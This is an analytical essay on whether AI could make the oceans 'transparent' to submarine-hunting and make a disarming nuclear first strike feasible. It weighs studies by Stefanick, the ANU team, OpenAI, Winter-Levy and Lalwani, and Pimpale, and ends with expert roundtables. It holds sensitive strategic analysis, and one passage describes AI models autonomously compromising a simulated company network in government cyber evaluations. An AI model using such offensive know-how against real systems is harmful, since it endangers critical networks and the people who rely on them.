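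### Bringing the sensors closer

Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, disagrees, writing that the submarine "will no longer move unseen". His argument relies on networks of drones and sensors as well as better software. This approach is more promising because it addresses the shortage of signal. Britain is spending £90 million on such a network, an "Atlantic Net" of autonomous vehicles, sensors and AI to track Russian submarines (Schuler, 2026, *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables*). DW describes Chinese research toward a detection network that would teach itself to keep up with submarines' evasive tactics.

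Software can combine the reports from such a network by simulating many paths the submarine might have taken and updating the probability of each with every new report. Finabel (2026) calls this Bayesian search. A search that finds nothing also changes the probabilities. Suppose a submarine is equally likely to be in either of two areas, and a search of the first has an 80% chance of detecting it if it is there. If that search finds nothing, the probability that the submarine is in the first area falls from 50% to 17%. But Finabel adds that passive sonar cannot reliably tell missile submarines from others, so the search may lead to the wrong boat.

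AI can also let an underwater drone analyze its own recordings and send back a short message instead of the raw data. This helps the drone stay hidden, because a loud acoustic signal reveals it. But the faintest submarines may be detectable only when a computer combines raw data from several sensors, and the short message leaves out most of that data.

Energy is a harder limit. Chinese researchers calculated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometers at 9.3 kilometers an hour, which is less than two weeks of travel. A missile submarine can stay at sea for months, so drones would have to follow it in relays, with no way to predict where the next handover would take place. Stefanick estimates that if drones can signal to one another over ten kilometers, covering ten million square kilometers would take about 100,000 of them, plus many more in transit or under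 repair. AI could steer all of them, but people would still have to build, refuel and maintain them.

### The Australian study

The Australian National University study *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) estimated an 80% probability that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s. "Transparent" here means that sensors will cover the sea finely enough to detect large foreign objects such as submarines.

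At a workshop in May 2019, the team chose ten relevant issues, including batteries, underwater communication, new sensors and the methods submarines use to hide (counter-detection). Each issue had two possible outcomes, such as batteries becoming good enough or not, and each outcome started with a probability of 50%. The team then judged how strongly one outcome would bring about another, always choosing 75% or 90%. It also took evidence from 16 publications, rated each publication's reliability and estimated how likely its evidence made a particular outcome. Finally, the team used Intelfuze, a program for intelligence analysts, to combine everything using subjective logic, a form of probability that also records how uncertain each probability is.

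The 80% figure accounts for the West's geographical advantages and some progress in hiding submarines (counter-detection). Without the geographical advantages, roughly the situation of a Western adversary, the probability was 71%. It was 88% with the geographical advantages but no counter-detection, and 83% with neither. The program's certainty ratings for these figures ranged from 65% to 79%.

The method makes the team's reasoning easy to check, and the reasoning is not very convincing. Of the 26 opinions on issues that help the searcher, 23 were 90%, so a high result was to be expected. One think tank report from 2015 supplied opinions on eight of the ten issues. The claim that new sensors will be able to detect quiet submarines was also put at 90%, and the evidence for it includes a paper on identifying sharks from traces of DNA in seawater. The model also counts progress in computing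 and batteries as helping the searcher but includes nothing that helps submarines hide better, although they could use the same technology.

Simple multiplication gives a lower figure. If transparency requires success in communication, computing, batteries, autonomous vehicles, sensors and the integration of all these, and each has an independent 90% chance, all six succeed only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The true figure should be higher if the six tend to advance together, but the calculation shows how much the 80% depends on how the model combines its parts.

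In a 2023 article in The Conversation, *Progress in detection tech could render submarines useless by the 2050s*, the Australian team described its model as "a series of educated guesses". By contrast, an earlier paper in the same university series, by the naval historian Norman Friedman, concluded that missile submarines would probably become less vulnerable. The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* notes that Western analysts already had "transparent oceans anxiety" in the 1970s and 1980s.

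Still, all three could be right, because they consider different periods. The Australian study covers the 2050s, while Stefanick focuses mainly on the next 20 years and Sanchez on the near term. Only the Australian study tries to allow for science nobody has done yet, which is sensible even if its percentages deserve little weight.

### OpenAI's tenfold supposition

If AI speeds up science, the technology of the 2050s could arrive early. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI that draws on interviews with national security leaders, ask what would happen if by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Ten years would then bring a century of progress at the old rate:

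equivalent year at the old rate = 2030 + 10 × (actual year − 2030)

Sensing in 2040 would be as advanced as it would otherwise have been in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines, which are meant to serve for decades. Pruet and colleagues write that before the last of them first deploys, the science would be fifty years ahead of the level expected when that submarine retires, which implies retirement in about 2080.

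The factor of ten is a supposition. Pruet and colleagues do not derive it from anything, and they say they avoid predicting timelines. But they argue that the example is "not purely speculative". Researchers have long used AI to separate magnetic signals from noise, and generative AI is beginning to help in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Such materials could make very sensitive magnetic sensors practical outside the laboratory, although Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

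Cheaper magnetic sensors would seriously threaten submarines in narrow waters. If each sensor had a range of one kilometer, 125 could form a detection line across a shallow strait 250 kilometers wide, but covering ten million square kilometers of open ocean would take more than three million. Even with a range of six kilometers, covering that area would take about 88,000 sensors, and they would have to be near the submarine's depth.

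In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues still considered it an open question whether AI could make truly novel discoveries. The theorems it has proved since then show that it can in mathematics. But unlike a proof, which a computer can check, a new sonar has to be tested at sea. Noise in the deep South China Sea varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, so a trial covering both seasons takes at least half a year, however quickly AI designed the equipment. Simulations could replace some trials, but only after someone has measured the waters being simulated. A navy searching for a rival's newest submarines also has few recordings of them with which to train its software.

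Production and deployment take time too. O'Connor reports in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (2026) that the US Navy's large Orca drone is about five years late and that another, Manta Ray, is about a decade from operation. Morgan Bazilian of the Colorado School of Mines told him that the United States and its allies lack a robust industrial base for such vehicles. Former navy secretary Richard Danzig, one of OpenAI's interviewees, thought that AI's military impact would depend mainly on whether armed forces could absorb it.

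The effect of these slower steps is easy to calculate. If AI makes a share *f* of the work ten times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/10)

In a hypothetical example, a new sensor network takes 20 years: eight for research and design, four for sea trials and eight for production and deployment. If AI made only the research and design ten times faster, the total would fall to 12.8 years, an overall speedup of about 1.6. Even if AI made 90% of the work ten times faster, the overall speedup would be only 5.3. AI might well help run shipyards and factories eventually, but a tenfold overall speedup would require it to accelerate nearly everything.

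A speedup of 1.6 would still give the searchers about 62 years of progress over a submarine's 40 years of service, and the navy can't replace the hull halfway through. Pruet and colleagues are therefore right that planners should not assume the old pace of progress, even though a century of progress in a decade looks far too fast for working sensor networks.

### How submarines can respond

Navies have protected their submarines mostly by making them quieter, isolating machinery from the hull and improving propellers. Further quieting brings less and less benefit once a submarine is hardly louder than the surrounding sea, and Stefanick expects only small gains over the next 20 years. A navy can add other protection without building a new submarine.

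A decoy can be as simple as an underwater loudspeaker playing a recording of a real submarine. Russia's Surrogat drone, according to its designers, can imitate a submarine, lay a false trail and travel 1,400 kilometers. Shallow water helps such decoys because it strips out the high frequencies that might distinguish them from real submarines at long range. Stefanick expects generative AI to improve the imitation but not revolutionize it.

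A country can also jam the sensors used to find its submarines, or attack the cables and satellites that carry their data. In 2021 someone cut the cables of a Norwegian undersea surveillance network. A network large enough to cover an ocean would be easy to notice, so the country would have years to prepare. But cutting the network's cables during a crisis might look like preparation for war, and by then the network could already have located the submarines.

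Russia and China keep their missile submarines in protected waters near home, known as bastions, where their own sensors, mines, ships and aircraft threaten any hunter. Each side is then searching for the other. If both searches are random, the chance that the defender finds the hunter first is

defender's rate of detection / (defender's rate + hunter's rate)

If the hunter would need 60 days on average to find the submarine, and the defender 20 days to find the hunter, the defender has a 75% chance of succeeding first. The defender can improve its odds by adding sensors. A submarine being followed can also lead the hunter past those sensors.

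AI may help the defender more in these waters. The defender has fixed sensors that record the same places all year, and it knows where its own submarines are, so it can label the recordings correctly for training. A foreign navy has to collect its training recordings in secret.

### American, Russian and Chinese boats

Stefanick works out how long a hunt in a bastion would take. Five missile submarines patrol separate zones with a total area of three million square kilometers, and ten American attack submarines search for them. He assumes, generously, that the hunters know the zones, detect everything within ten kilometers, have no false alarms and meet no resistance. They would need 63 days to sweep the whole area once. Because the missile submarines move, one may enter water the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding a given boat after *t* days is

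1 − e^(−*t*/63)

The hunters need about 180 days to have a 95% chance of finding any particular submarine. After 60 days, they have only about a 10% chance of having found all five. If AI tripled their detection range, a full sweep would take 21 days, and the chance of finding all five within 60 days would rise to about 75%. Better software could therefore matter a great deal in a long war, but even with the longer range, the hunters would have less than a 5% chance of finding any particular submarine in a single day.

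American missile submarines patrol areas of the Atlantic and Pacific about ten times as large. Under the same assumptions, an enemy would have only a 9% chance of finding a given boat in 60 days. The real chance is surely much lower, since the American Ohio class is probably the quietest of all nuclear submarines. Stefanick considers these boats essentially invulnerable at sea for the next 20 years and beyond. He doesn't give the maximum distance at which an enemy could hear one, which Snyder and Pelopidas wanted from Lieber and Press.

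Russia's newest missile submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones, but they patrol mainly in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk. Since Finland joined NATO, some of their most sensitive northern bases have been within 200 kilometers of the alliance's territory. An American submarine that starts following a Russian one as it leaves port avoids a long search. Following a submarine this way is harder than it was in the Cold War, because the American submarine needs to be quieter and faster than its target.

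Chinese boats are probably the most exposed of the three. There are conflicting estimates of how noisy they are, but American naval intelligence judged in 2009 that the Jin class was easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines. To reach the open Pacific, they have to pass through straits that the United States and Japan monitor. They can avoid the straits by staying in the South China Sea or Yellow Sea, where China is building its own surveillance network. In 2018 James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress that the Chinese submarines were "not so loud" that the Navy could count on finding them after a crisis began. He wanted American submarines to follow each one from the start of its patrol.

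The danger to Russian and Chinese missile submarines therefore depends partly on how many attack submarines the United States is willing to spare. It had 96 in 1985 and 50 in 2022. Stefanick's two hunts, one against each country, would together occupy 20. In a war over Taiwan, the Navy would also need attack submarines to sink Chinese ships and protect its aircraft carriers.

Today's sensors threaten the United States the least, but it would lose the most if OpenAI's supposition came true. It keeps a larger share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does, and it relies almost entirely on stealth to protect them at sea. Stefanick suggests that the United States could adopt some of its rivals' protective measures near its own ports, which would require the Navy to change how it thinks about submarine security.

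## The dispute over advanced AI and a disarming strike, 2025 and 2026

To disarm a rival, an attacker has to deal with its submarines, launchers, silos, bombers and commanders at the same time. In 2025 and 2026 several writers asked whether a country with much better AI than its rival could manage this. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, think it probably could not. They argued this in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* and in a long interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, released in March 2026 as *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*. On the other side is Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who used to test AI models for a living. He wrote both the AI Frontiers article on the AI capabilities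 gap and the longer essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*

In a 2025 commentary for LawAI, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib consider what would happen if one country were the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They argue that if nuclear deterrence survives, that country will not "rule the world", but if deterrence fails, everyone is in danger, because threatened states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang similarly distinguish two kinds of advantage that AI might give a state. One is "subnuclear dominance", in which its cyberweapons and drones overwhelm its rivals but leave their nuclear forces intact. The other is a "strategic monopoly" that puts its rivals at its mercy.

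Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that deterrence would still limit a country with an economic advantage. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Yet the United States has little power to make Russia or North Korea give up anything they consider vital.

### Finding every weapon

Winter-Levy and Lalwani see three ways to stop a rival from retaliating: destroying all its weapons, disabling the networks that would carry the order to use them, and shooting down the missiles it fires. They accept that AI would help find mobile launchers. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so an attacker has pictures for training recognition software. Software that narrows down where a launcher might be also cuts the number of warheads needed to cover the area, perhaps by orders of magnitude.

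But the attacker has to find every launcher within minutes or hours, and the defender can interfere cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building decoys or having its crews drive faster. In a crisis it can also attack the satellites looking for the launchers. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect submarines to be at least as hard to find, and cite Stefanick's work on the physics of detecting them.

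The political scientist James Fearon adds another defense, random choice, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). If a general privately flips a coin to choose his line of attack, no AI can anticipate the choice, because it lacks the detailed physical information needed to predict the coin. A launcher crew could choose its next hiding place the same way, which would defeat software that has learned the crew's habits but would not hide the crew from an overhead sensor. Nets and decoys are also less dependable than Winter-Levy and Lalwani imply. Better sensors might see through them, and a state that has never faced such sensors can't be sure which of its countermeasures still work.

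### Disabling command and control

An attacker who cannot find every weapon might try to stop the order to fire. The American command system has more than 150 parts by Winter-Levy and Lalwani's count, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. In Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, the defense analyst Iskander Rehman cites an estimate of more than 250. Some countries' command bunkers lie 700 meters underground. AI is little use against these bunkers because they are harder to reach than to find.

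Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that large numbers of fast autonomous weapons could knock out the more exposed parts of such a system before anyone could respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more concerned about cyberattack, which they consider both the most plausible way for AI to make a difference here and the hardest to assess. An attacker might blind a warning system or block launch orders. Even a short delay would give the attacker more time to hunt for launchers and submarines.

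They give several reasons to doubt that a cyberattack on nuclear command networks would work. These are probably among a state's best-defended networks, with several channels running on different software and frequencies, and some parts may not be digital. An intruder would probably have to stay inside for a long time, and a rival that discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of an attack. The intruder also can't test its malware on the real network, so it has to build a model of a system it knows little about.

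Even cutting the network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, and it may contain an order to fire. Russia reportedly keeps its Perimetr system for a similar purpose. Rehman adds that North Korea announced in 2022 that it would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

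AI hacking has improved very quickly since Winter-Levy and Lalwani gave their interview. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which the UK AI Security Institute had built to test such models. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a much harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

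GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

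The models could reach Zero Energy and explore it for hours, but a state can keep the launch computers in its nuclear command network physically separate from every outside network. Fearon proposes rigorously enforcing this separation, or air gap, to counter the threat of AI hacking. An attacker who got in would also have to keep the access hidden, perhaps for months, and then use it successfully against several dissimilar channels at a chosen minute, on the first attempt. Twelve successes in twelve runs don't establish that reliability, because a model with a true success rate of only 78% would achieve them about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

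Malware can still get past an air gap. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control computers had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. Warning data also has to travel from satellites and radars to leaders, which gives an intruder more openings than a launch console does. Winter-Levy and Lalwani want nuclear states to search their own systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, and the progress since April makes that more urgent.

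### Missile defense

A disarming strike could leave some of the rival's missiles intact if the attacker's defenses were good enough to stop them. The attacker would have to detect the launches, track perhaps hundreds of missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound, and destroy them in less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI could help to predict trajectories, tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. But the software needs reliable examples of the rival's decoys, and the rival can conceal them or mislead anyone watching its missile tests. The United States is discussing a system that might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani think it could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

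The United States currently has only 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target, according to Pimpale. If it fires four at each warhead and their misses are independent, it has a 96% chance of stopping any one warhead (1 − 0.45⁴). It can then engage only 11 warheads, with a 63% chance of stopping them all. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

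Even a perfect missile defense would leave other means of delivery. Fearon thinks a threatened state might smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also mention this option, along with Russia's Poseidon torpedo. Smuggled weapons would preserve deterrence but carry serious risks. A bomb in a foreign city is much harder to guard than a missile in a silo, and its discovery could start the war its owner wanted to prevent.

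### Pimpale's six conditions

Pimpale agrees that all of this is very hard today. In the AI Frontiers article, he lists six conditions an attacker must meet together. He argues that these conditions have protected nuclear states because meeting them is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible.

| Condition | How Pimpale thinks an AI lead could help |
|---|---|
| Suppress launch on warning | Low-flying missiles from submarines that cover 2,000 km in ten minutes; cyberattacks that confuse or delay the warning |
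| Locate and destroy submarines | Radar and laser satellites to find them, underwater drones to follow them |
| Locate and destroy mobile launchers | The same radar satellites |
| Destroy all silos | Faster and more precise missiles |
| Defend against surviving missiles | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Precise, very small warheads that kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions |

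Pimpale's argument relies on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel a given amount of the other side's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defense costs too much to be worthwhile. But if AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival still pays $1 million for a missile, building interceptors makes sense. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

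He supports this with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% or 22% on sales and administration. Most of the spending in these two categories pays for intellectual work that AI might do. The remaining 31% to 51% goes mainly to building and launching rockets.

These accounts do not support Pimpale's factor of ten. If AI did all the research, sales and administration at no cost, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two to three (1/0.51 ≈ 2.0 and 1/0.31 ≈ 3.2). Production would also have to become far cheaper. Pimpale partly answers this by arguing that the parts are expensive for the same reason as the rockets. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand, because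 few buyers share the cost of designing and testing it.

But a country that ordered 100,000 interceptors could spread those design costs over all of them without any AI. Most of its spending would then go to materials, propellant and factory work, where AI saves least unless robots improve too. Interceptors may well become cheap enough for a superpower to buy in such numbers, but a rival with good factories could mass-produce missiles in the same way, and then the ratio might not change much.

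The longer essay describes a surprise attack in peacetime, which Pimpale considers most feasible, when the attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea. Missiles from nearby submarines or weapons in orbit could hit inland targets in under ten minutes, but he estimates that leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order retaliation. About 100,000 interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that escaped the strike. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt this, and that either would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI.

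According to the essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18, because interceptors circle the whole planet and only a few are within reach when a missile takes off. It would need many times more for a modern missile that accelerates faster. At the Hwasong-18 rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 missiles fired together from one area. That might be enough after a very successful first strike, but it would probably be too few if the rival had already sent its launchers into the field.

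### Destroying everything at once

An attacker that is very good at each task can still easily fail at the whole. If it has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, its chance of destroying all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

For 100 launchers, with a 99% chance against each, it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The chance of doing both is 22%. The attacker would need a 99.9% chance of destroying each target to have a 90% chance of destroying all 110.

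Missile defense greatly improves these odds, which is why Pimpale considers it the key to the plan. If it stops 96% of missiles and each launcher has one missile, a launcher does harm only if it survives (1%) and its missile gets through (4%). The chance that none of the hundred launchers does harm then rises from 37% to 96%. Missile defense helps less against submarines, because one that survives with 16 missiles still has about an even chance of getting at least one through. The chance that none of the ten submarines does harm rises only from 60% to 78%. Overall, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation rises from 22% to 75%. Most of the remaining risk comes from submarines, and interceptors in orbit are least effective against 16 missiles launched from one spot.

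All these figures assume that failures are independent, but they probably would not be. The attacker would use the same sensors and software against every submarine, so whatever causes them to miss one may cause them to miss all the others. The table shows how much this changes the results for the ten submarines.

| Assumption | Chance of destroying all ten | Average number surviving | When the attack fails |
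|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance against each, independently | 60% | 0.5 | Usually one survives |
| 95% chance against each, but all succeed or fail together | 95% | 0.5 | All ten survive |
| As in the top row, but with a 20% chance of a secret countermeasure that cuts each chance to 50% | 48% | 1.4 | About five survive if the countermeasure works |

Related failures can therefore help the attacker. If all the submarines have the same noisy pump, a navy that can hear one can hear them all, and its chance of complete success rises from 60% to 95%. If every weapon in a large force hides the same way, multiplying the chances of finding each one as if they were independent makes the force look safer than it is. A mix of submarines, launchers and silos is better protection, because a single flaw is unlikely to expose all three.

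The secret countermeasure is probably the more realistic case. The attacker's 95% would come from simulations and trials against its own submarines, so it would leave out anything the rival has kept hidden. The attacker also has to guess the 20%, because it has no way to calculate it.

### How certain an attacker must be

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper mostly about the race to AGI, includes a formula for how much an attacker must stand to gain before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. Let *π* be the probability that the strike prevents retaliation, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if it does not, and *I* the cost of attacking. The gain must be at least

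(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

With *I* left out for simplicity, a strike with a 22% chance of success is worthwhile only if the gain is about three and a half times the damage from retaliation. At 75% the gain must be a third of the damage, and at 99% a hundredth. Most governments would not accept even a hundredth of the harm from losing several cities for anything they want from a rival.

The formula assumes that a government is safe if it does not attack. A leader who expects the rival to strike within hours has no safe choice and may accept much worse odds. A crisis therefore makes leaders more willing to strike first, but it also makes the strike less likely to work, because the launchers leave their garrisons.

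Strategists also disagree about whether a strike has to destroy every weapon to be worthwhile. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the rest could still devastate the United States. The US government has long favored damage limitation, the view that being able to destroy most of a rival's weapons is worthwhile because losing two cities is far better than losing twenty. A flaw shared by all ten submarines helps an attacker who needs to destroy every one, but an attacker who wants to limit the damage should worry about failures that leave all ten free to fire.

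A leader would also have to believe the estimate before ordering a strike. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty, and doubts that the president would accept this without question. Nobody can rehearse such an attack. Fearon contrasts it with a national air traffic system, which operators can test and correct. AI might improve simulations of an attack, but officials would struggle to tell whether the new simulations were better or badly misleading. American and Israeli intelligence disagreed about how many launchers Iran had left even after weeks of bombing. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also note that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders did not think the public would tolerate it.

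This is the strongest part of the case for deterrence, but it depends on leaders being careful. By the mid-2030s a president may have spent years with AI advisers that are nearly always right, and automation bias could lead the president to trust their untested claim about Chinese submarines too. Doubt about an untested system also protects a country less against threats than against an attack. Pimpale points out that a country could openly display its new forces and demand that its rival give in. The rival would then have to judge a system that nobody had tested, and could be destroyed if it guessed wrong.

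### Whether the defender adapts in time

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that much of the dispute depends on how quickly AI progress becomes a military advantage compared with how quickly the threatened state adapts. If adaptation falls behind, a dangerous period begins. They take seriously the possibility of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months. Even then, they expect testing, doctrine and bureaucracy to slow its military use.

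They also note that some advances would be easier to hide than others. A rival can see a country filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defense, but it might not notice that better software was getting more information from satellite images the country already had.

Pimpale's plan depends on surprise, but it also requires an enormous construction program that would be hard to hide. A government that saw 100,000 interceptors going into orbit would have good reason to disperse its launchers, keep more submarines at sea and adopt launch on warning, and it could do so long before the system was complete. Pimpale suggests that the attacker could disguise nuclear weapons in orbit as something harmless, such as data centers, but he admits that espionage could expose the scheme. He also concedes that preserving the ability to retaliate is usually easier than building a defense.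 He thinks the attacker might still succeed if its AI let it answer each countermeasure before the defender could devise the next.

The lead must also last long enough to prepare the attack. Pimpale put the American lead over China at seven months, but the attack he describes would take two to five years to prepare. Unless the lead grew, China would have equally good AI before most of the interceptors were in orbit. He thinks it might grow, because better AI speeds up AI research and governments may stop laboratories from leaking secrets to one another. His timetable for AI now looks cautious. He expected AI to complete software tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. However, faster progress helps an attacker only if its rival is not making the same progress a few months behind.

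The capabilities-gap argument is therefore more convincing against Russia, which has hardly any AI industry, than against China. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches similar conclusions. It considers an attack on the weapons alone unlikely to work, but finds it plausible that a first strike combined with missile defenses could succeed. In its account, deterrence mainly gains time, which China could use to apply its own AI to its factories and weapons, so the United States probably could not disarm it. Russia could not do the same, and would eventually become so weak that nobody would need to attack it. Small nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm. The forecast for Russia is doubtful, since North Korea has been far poorer than its enemies for decades and they have not been able to disarm it.

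Rehman, who wrote his essay while at RAND, expects AI to speed up and distort the contest between hiders and finders but not end it. He thinks any decisive lead may be brief and hard to recognize at the time. In 1949 American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior American officials still did not believe it. Nothing comparable would reveal that a rival had built a superintelligence. This uncertainty might discourage a first strike, because the attacker could not be sure of its advantage, but it could also drive an arms race.

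*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about the defender's position. If AI finds a weakness in submarines that must serve for decades, there may be no practical way to fix it. The paper still expects constant innovation to preserve some means of retaliation, but it too warns of an arms race.

Adaptation also brings dangers. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that launchers have more accidents if crews drive them faster, and that keeping radio silence and letting junior commanders launch are also risky.

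Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree with Geist and Lohn that even mistaken fear of a first strike is dangerous, and explain why AI could increase that fear. Governments cannot count AI as they count missiles, so two rivals may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Secret cyberattacks add to the uncertainty, because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its forces were already compromised.

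A state that fears falling behind might also attack the AI itself. In the AI Frontiers article, Pimpale's options for the defender range from poisoning a rival's training data to bombing its data centers, and he warns that they work only if the defender acts early. This gives a frightened government a reason to act before it has good evidence. Another chapter of the Perry World House volume describes a war in which a state strikes on incomplete information because it thinks a rival will soon be able to neutralize its nuclear forces. Fearon replies that AGI is unlikely to end any country's vulnerability to nuclear attack, so neither racing nor preemption makes sense.

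Pimpale's remaining option is a treaty that limits satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. He doubts that the leading country would sign, because he thinks only its rival would benefit. But the leader would also benefit if the treaty kept a frightened rival from bombing its data centers or putting its missiles on hair-trigger alert.

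## Expert roundtables and unofficial talks between nuclear rivals

A treaty limiting the search for hidden weapons would need terms that both the side searching and the side hiding them could accept. Governments are slow to discuss such terms officially, so many early ideas come from private meetings of experts, some of them from rival states.

The invited experts often speak on condition that nobody will quote them by name. Perry World House's *New Age of Nuclearity* (2025), for example, draws on a private workshop under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule makes it easier for officials to admit doubts that would be awkward in public, but readers can't tell how many participants held a given view. Wording that both sides have accepted is better evidence, although people who disagree can often accept the same vague sentence. If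 a report leaves out a subject, that proves little, because the participants may have discussed it and decided not to publish what they said.

### The Washington roundtable of February 2026

The Federation of American Scientists convened more than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and philanthropy in Washington on February 10, 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, paid for the event and helped organize it. The federation had held a meeting on AI and nuclear command a year earlier. In March 2026 it published an account of the new discussion with a list of policy options. It said individual participants did not necessarily endorse the options.

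The participants distinguished eight areas in which nuclear forces could use AI:

- weapons research and development
- situation monitoring, which includes surveillance and early warning
- advice to leaders
- planning
- communications
- diagnostics and maintenance
- force management, such as training and logistics
- force direction, which ranges from sending orders more reliably to launching weapons automatically

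The panelists considered research one of the less risky uses of AI, but thought using it to advise leaders could be extremely dangerous. One panelist defended responding slowly to an apparent attack because the delay also gives diplomats time to talk.

The federation warns that AI may erode some countries' capability for "assured retaliation" (second-strike capability) by helping to find hidden weapons. A country that fears this may feel it has to use its weapons before an attacker finds and destroys them. The warning is a single sentence, with no countries, dates or indication of how many participants agreed. It is fair evidence that Washington specialists take the danger seriously, but no evidence that the danger is real.

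The participants also agreed that there are workable ways to reduce the risks of AI in surveillance without losing its benefits. This is hard to reconcile with the warning, since an attacker would use surveillance to find the weapons. They were most likely thinking of mistakes by American software. Testing and human review can reduce mistakes, but they do not reassure a country whose launchers the software identifies correctly. The federation's policy options have the same gap. They include "imagery triage" among the lower-risk uses that the government should try first, but sorting images is one of the steps in hunting for launchers where machine learning helps most.

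The roundtable reached no single conclusion on whether AI makes nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous. The federation recommends specifying the function, the system and the human role before judging the risk. This is sensible because software that predicts when a missile part will fail has little in common with software that advises a president. But the assessment should also consider how a rival will react, since even a system that works perfectly can frighten another country into putting its missiles on alert.

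### Austin Long's ranking

Long wrote a paper for the participants to read beforehand, the same one that describes machine learning's role in American targeting. In it, he compares each use of AI with the procedure it would replace.

| Function | Possible use of AI | Long's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Predicting repairs, updating cryptographic keys | Clear benefit, modest or negligible risk |
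| Planning | Sorting satellite images, planning bomber routes | Probably on the less risky side |
| Situation monitoring | Combining radar, infrared and intelligence data for early warning | Some benefit, probably modest risk of false alarms |
| Force direction | Finding new routes for launch orders when links fail | Lower risk |
| Force direction | Redesigning an attack while it is under way | High risk, even with presidential authorization |
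| Decision-making | Informing and advising a president | Risk probably grows with each step toward an AI adviser |
| Decision-making | Deciding on a launch without people | Extreme risk |

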